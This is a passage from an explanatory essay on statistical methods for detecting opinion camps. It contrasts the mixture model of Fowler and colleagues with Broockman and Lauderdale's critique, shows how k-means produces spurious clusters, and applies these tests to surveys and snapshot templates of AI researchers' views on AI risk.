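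The model then calculates how likely each type would be to give all of a person's answers. Suppose Conversians have an 80% chance of giving a particular answer to each of 20 questions, and one respondent gives that answer to 16 of them. A Conversian would produce this exact pattern about 45 times in a million (0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴), and someone answering at random would produce it about once in a million (0.5²⁰). The respondent is therefore much more likely to be a Conversian than inattentive, unless Conversians are extremely rare. With only three questions, a Conversian would be just about four times as likely as a random answerer to match on all three, which helps explain why the method needs at least 20 questions per person.

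This is a mixture model, which means it treats the population as a mix of types and estimates each type's share along with the model's other parameters. Fowler and colleagues estimated that 72.8% of respondents were Downsians, about one in five were Conversians and 6.5% were inattentive. When they removed everyone who didn't fit the scale, the remaining opinions still formed a single hump, with somewhat fewer people in the middle.

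They concluded that America has many genuine moderates. But even by this model's estimates, a respondent near the middle of the scale had just under a 50% chance of being a Conversian, so calling everyone there a moderate would be wrong nearly half the time.

The minimum-wage questions provided a check. Downsians near the middle were the group most likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and setting it at $15, as real moderates should. Conversians supported the $15 wage even more than liberal Downsians did, but they gave conservative answers on abortion.

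### A line against a point

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, a reply to the paper of the same title, argue that the model greatly overestimates how many people fit the scale, because it requires all Conversians to have the same probability of giving each answer. The model could classify libertarians, who are liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones, as Conversians, or it could classify people with the reverse opinions that way, but not both, although neither group fits the scale.

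The model represents Downsians by a line, placed wherever it fits best, and Conversians by a single point. More people will be close to a line than to a point, whatever they believe. When Broockman and Lauderdale simulated voters with opinions on two sets of issues, the model correctly classified one mixed group as Conversians but classified the opposite group as Downsian moderates.

A larger simulation covered 15 policy areas with five questions each. It included 5,000 voters whose opinions were unrelated across areas, so no liberal–conservative scale could describe them. The model classified three-quarters of these voters as Downsians. They were about twice as likely to be labeled moderates as voters who did fit the scale.

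The most damaging test of the 72.8% figure used artificial data that matched the real surveys in size and in the correlations between questions. A single process generated everyone's answers, with no separate types of people. Fitting the model to these data still gave about the same share of Downsians, so the original estimate can't show how many types of people there are.

Other research also suggests a less ideological public. Broockman and Lauderdale cite findings that one dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in Americans' expressed opinions, and that on a typical issue only 18% of voters support a policy more moderate than both parties' positions. The minimum-wage check is still some evidence that Fowler and colleagues found real moderates, at least on that issue. But the reply removes the reason to think that most people with middling scores are moderate on most issues.

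Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering graded answers, like Broockman's seven policies, because a yes-or-no answer can't show that someone is moderate on that issue. They also recommend surveying the same people repeatedly. A conservative who gives a liberal answer on abortion once may have slipped, but one who gives it every time probably means it. Repeated surveys would also show which AI researchers have stable opinions.

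### How to test for groups

To find out whether people form camps, a survey designer can start by looking for a gap between them, but a short questionnaire may hide it. Suppose AI researchers belong to two equal camps, "alarmed" and "calm", and each answer has a 75% chance of matching the person's camp. On a three-question survey, 22% would give no alarmed answers, 28% would give one, 28% would give two and 22% would give three. Most people would give mixed answers even though everyone belonged to a camp. With 20 questions, about 10% would give exactly five alarmed answers and another 10% would give exactly 15, but only 1% would give ten. The gap becomes visible because answers that don't match a person's camp tend to average out over more questions.

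The next step is to compare explanations, such as a model that sorts people into groups and one that places them along one or more continuous scales. The better model is the one that more accurately predicts answers not used to build it, such as a tenth of the answers that the researcher set aside beforehand. Testing the models on the answers used to build them would favor whichever was more flexible. The dispute over *Moderates* shows that the models also need comparable flexibility. A fair comparison between a single scale and mixed opinions would have to allow for many kinds of mixture.

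It also matters what the method finds when there are no groups, because common clustering algorithms can return groups anyway, as Baldassarri and Gelman warned. Suppose ten researchers rate their concern about AI from 1 to 10 and each gives a different whole number, so the ratings are evenly spread. K-means, a popular method, will still put ratings 1 to 5 in one cluster and 6 to 10 in another if it is set to find two clusters.

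| | Calm cluster | Alarmed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Average | 3 | 8 |

The averages are far apart, and the division accounts for 76% of the variation in the ratings. An analyst could easily present this as strong evidence of two camps, even though the researcher who answered 5 is only one point from the nearest member of the other cluster and four points from the calmest member of their own. The method would also find three clusters if set to find three, and they would account for 89% of the variation. Even cutting a bell curve in half accounts for about 64% of its variation.

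To guard against this, a researcher can generate artificial data with the same correlations but no groups, as Broockman and Lauderdale did. If the method produces equally convincing camps in the artificial data, the camps in the real data are only weak evidence that distinct groups exist.

Finally, the groups should reappear in new data. Broockman and Lauderdale found that the Conversians leaned conservative in some years and liberal or moderate in others, which suggests that the model wasn't finding a stable group of people. But reappearance alone is weak evidence that the groups are real, because ten new researchers with evenly spread ratings would split between 5 and 6 again. Surveying the same people twice is more informative, since it shows whether those near the boundary stay on their side of it.

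Field's survey was too small for these tests, and too few of Grace and colleagues' participants answered the same questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects repeated, graded forecasts, which is closer to what Broockman and Lauderdale recommend. But it would need more questions about alignment and policy to identify camps in the risk debate.

### AI Views Snapshots

A reader can understand one researcher's views without knowing whether the whole field forms clusters. In *AI Views Snapshots* (December 2023), Rob Bensinger, who had surveyed 44 people working on AI risk in 2021, complained that discussions of AI risk on Twitter and similar sites tended to be about whether someone belonged to the "Rightthink Tribe" or the "Wrongthink Tribe", and whether they were a doomer. He proposed a template on which people instead record their views question by question, choosing a broad range of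 probabilities for each.

Such a template preserves mixed views. Boris could mark a high probability for a fast takeoff and a low one for a failure of alignment, and nobody would need to average them. Readers could see where two people disagreed and ask about that. The template would also record opinions that people rarely publish. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that many ideas about AI safety exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs.

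Broad ranges suit the subject because few people can defend the difference between 12% and 15%. They also make it harder to report a rough guess as if it were a measurement. But they can hide disagreements. A range from 10% to 50%, for example, would cover more than half of the 59 AI safety leaders' estimates of existential risk. A small change of mind near a boundary would also look as large as a move across a whole range.

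More seriously, snapshots don't record how a person's answers fit together. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of a takeoff within a year at 50% and the chance that alignment fails at 50%. One thinks alignment will fail if takeoff is fast, and only then, so the chance of both happening is 50%. The other thinks that only a slow takeoff would give misaligned systems time to spread through the economy unnoticed, so the chance of both is zero. Their snapshots would be identical, though they would disagree completely about whether slowing takeoff would make the world safer. Asking them one more question, how likely alignment is to fail if takeoff is fast, would reveal the difference.

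A probability also doesn't show how much thought went into it. PhilPapers' options would help, since respondents could mark a question as unclear or say they didn't know enough to answer. They would also have let Thomas Dietterich reject the 2023 survey's assumption that high-level machine intelligence would exist and still answer everything else.

Snapshots that people post under their own names are better for understanding individuals than for measuring how common each opinion is. The people who fill them in probably already enjoy arguing about AI in public, and an employee of an AI company may hesitate to publish a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The 2020 PhilPapers survey was anonymous by default but let respondents choose to make their answers public eventually. A similar survey about AI with the same rule could include researchers who would never post a snapshot, and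 its organizers could ask them again a year later.
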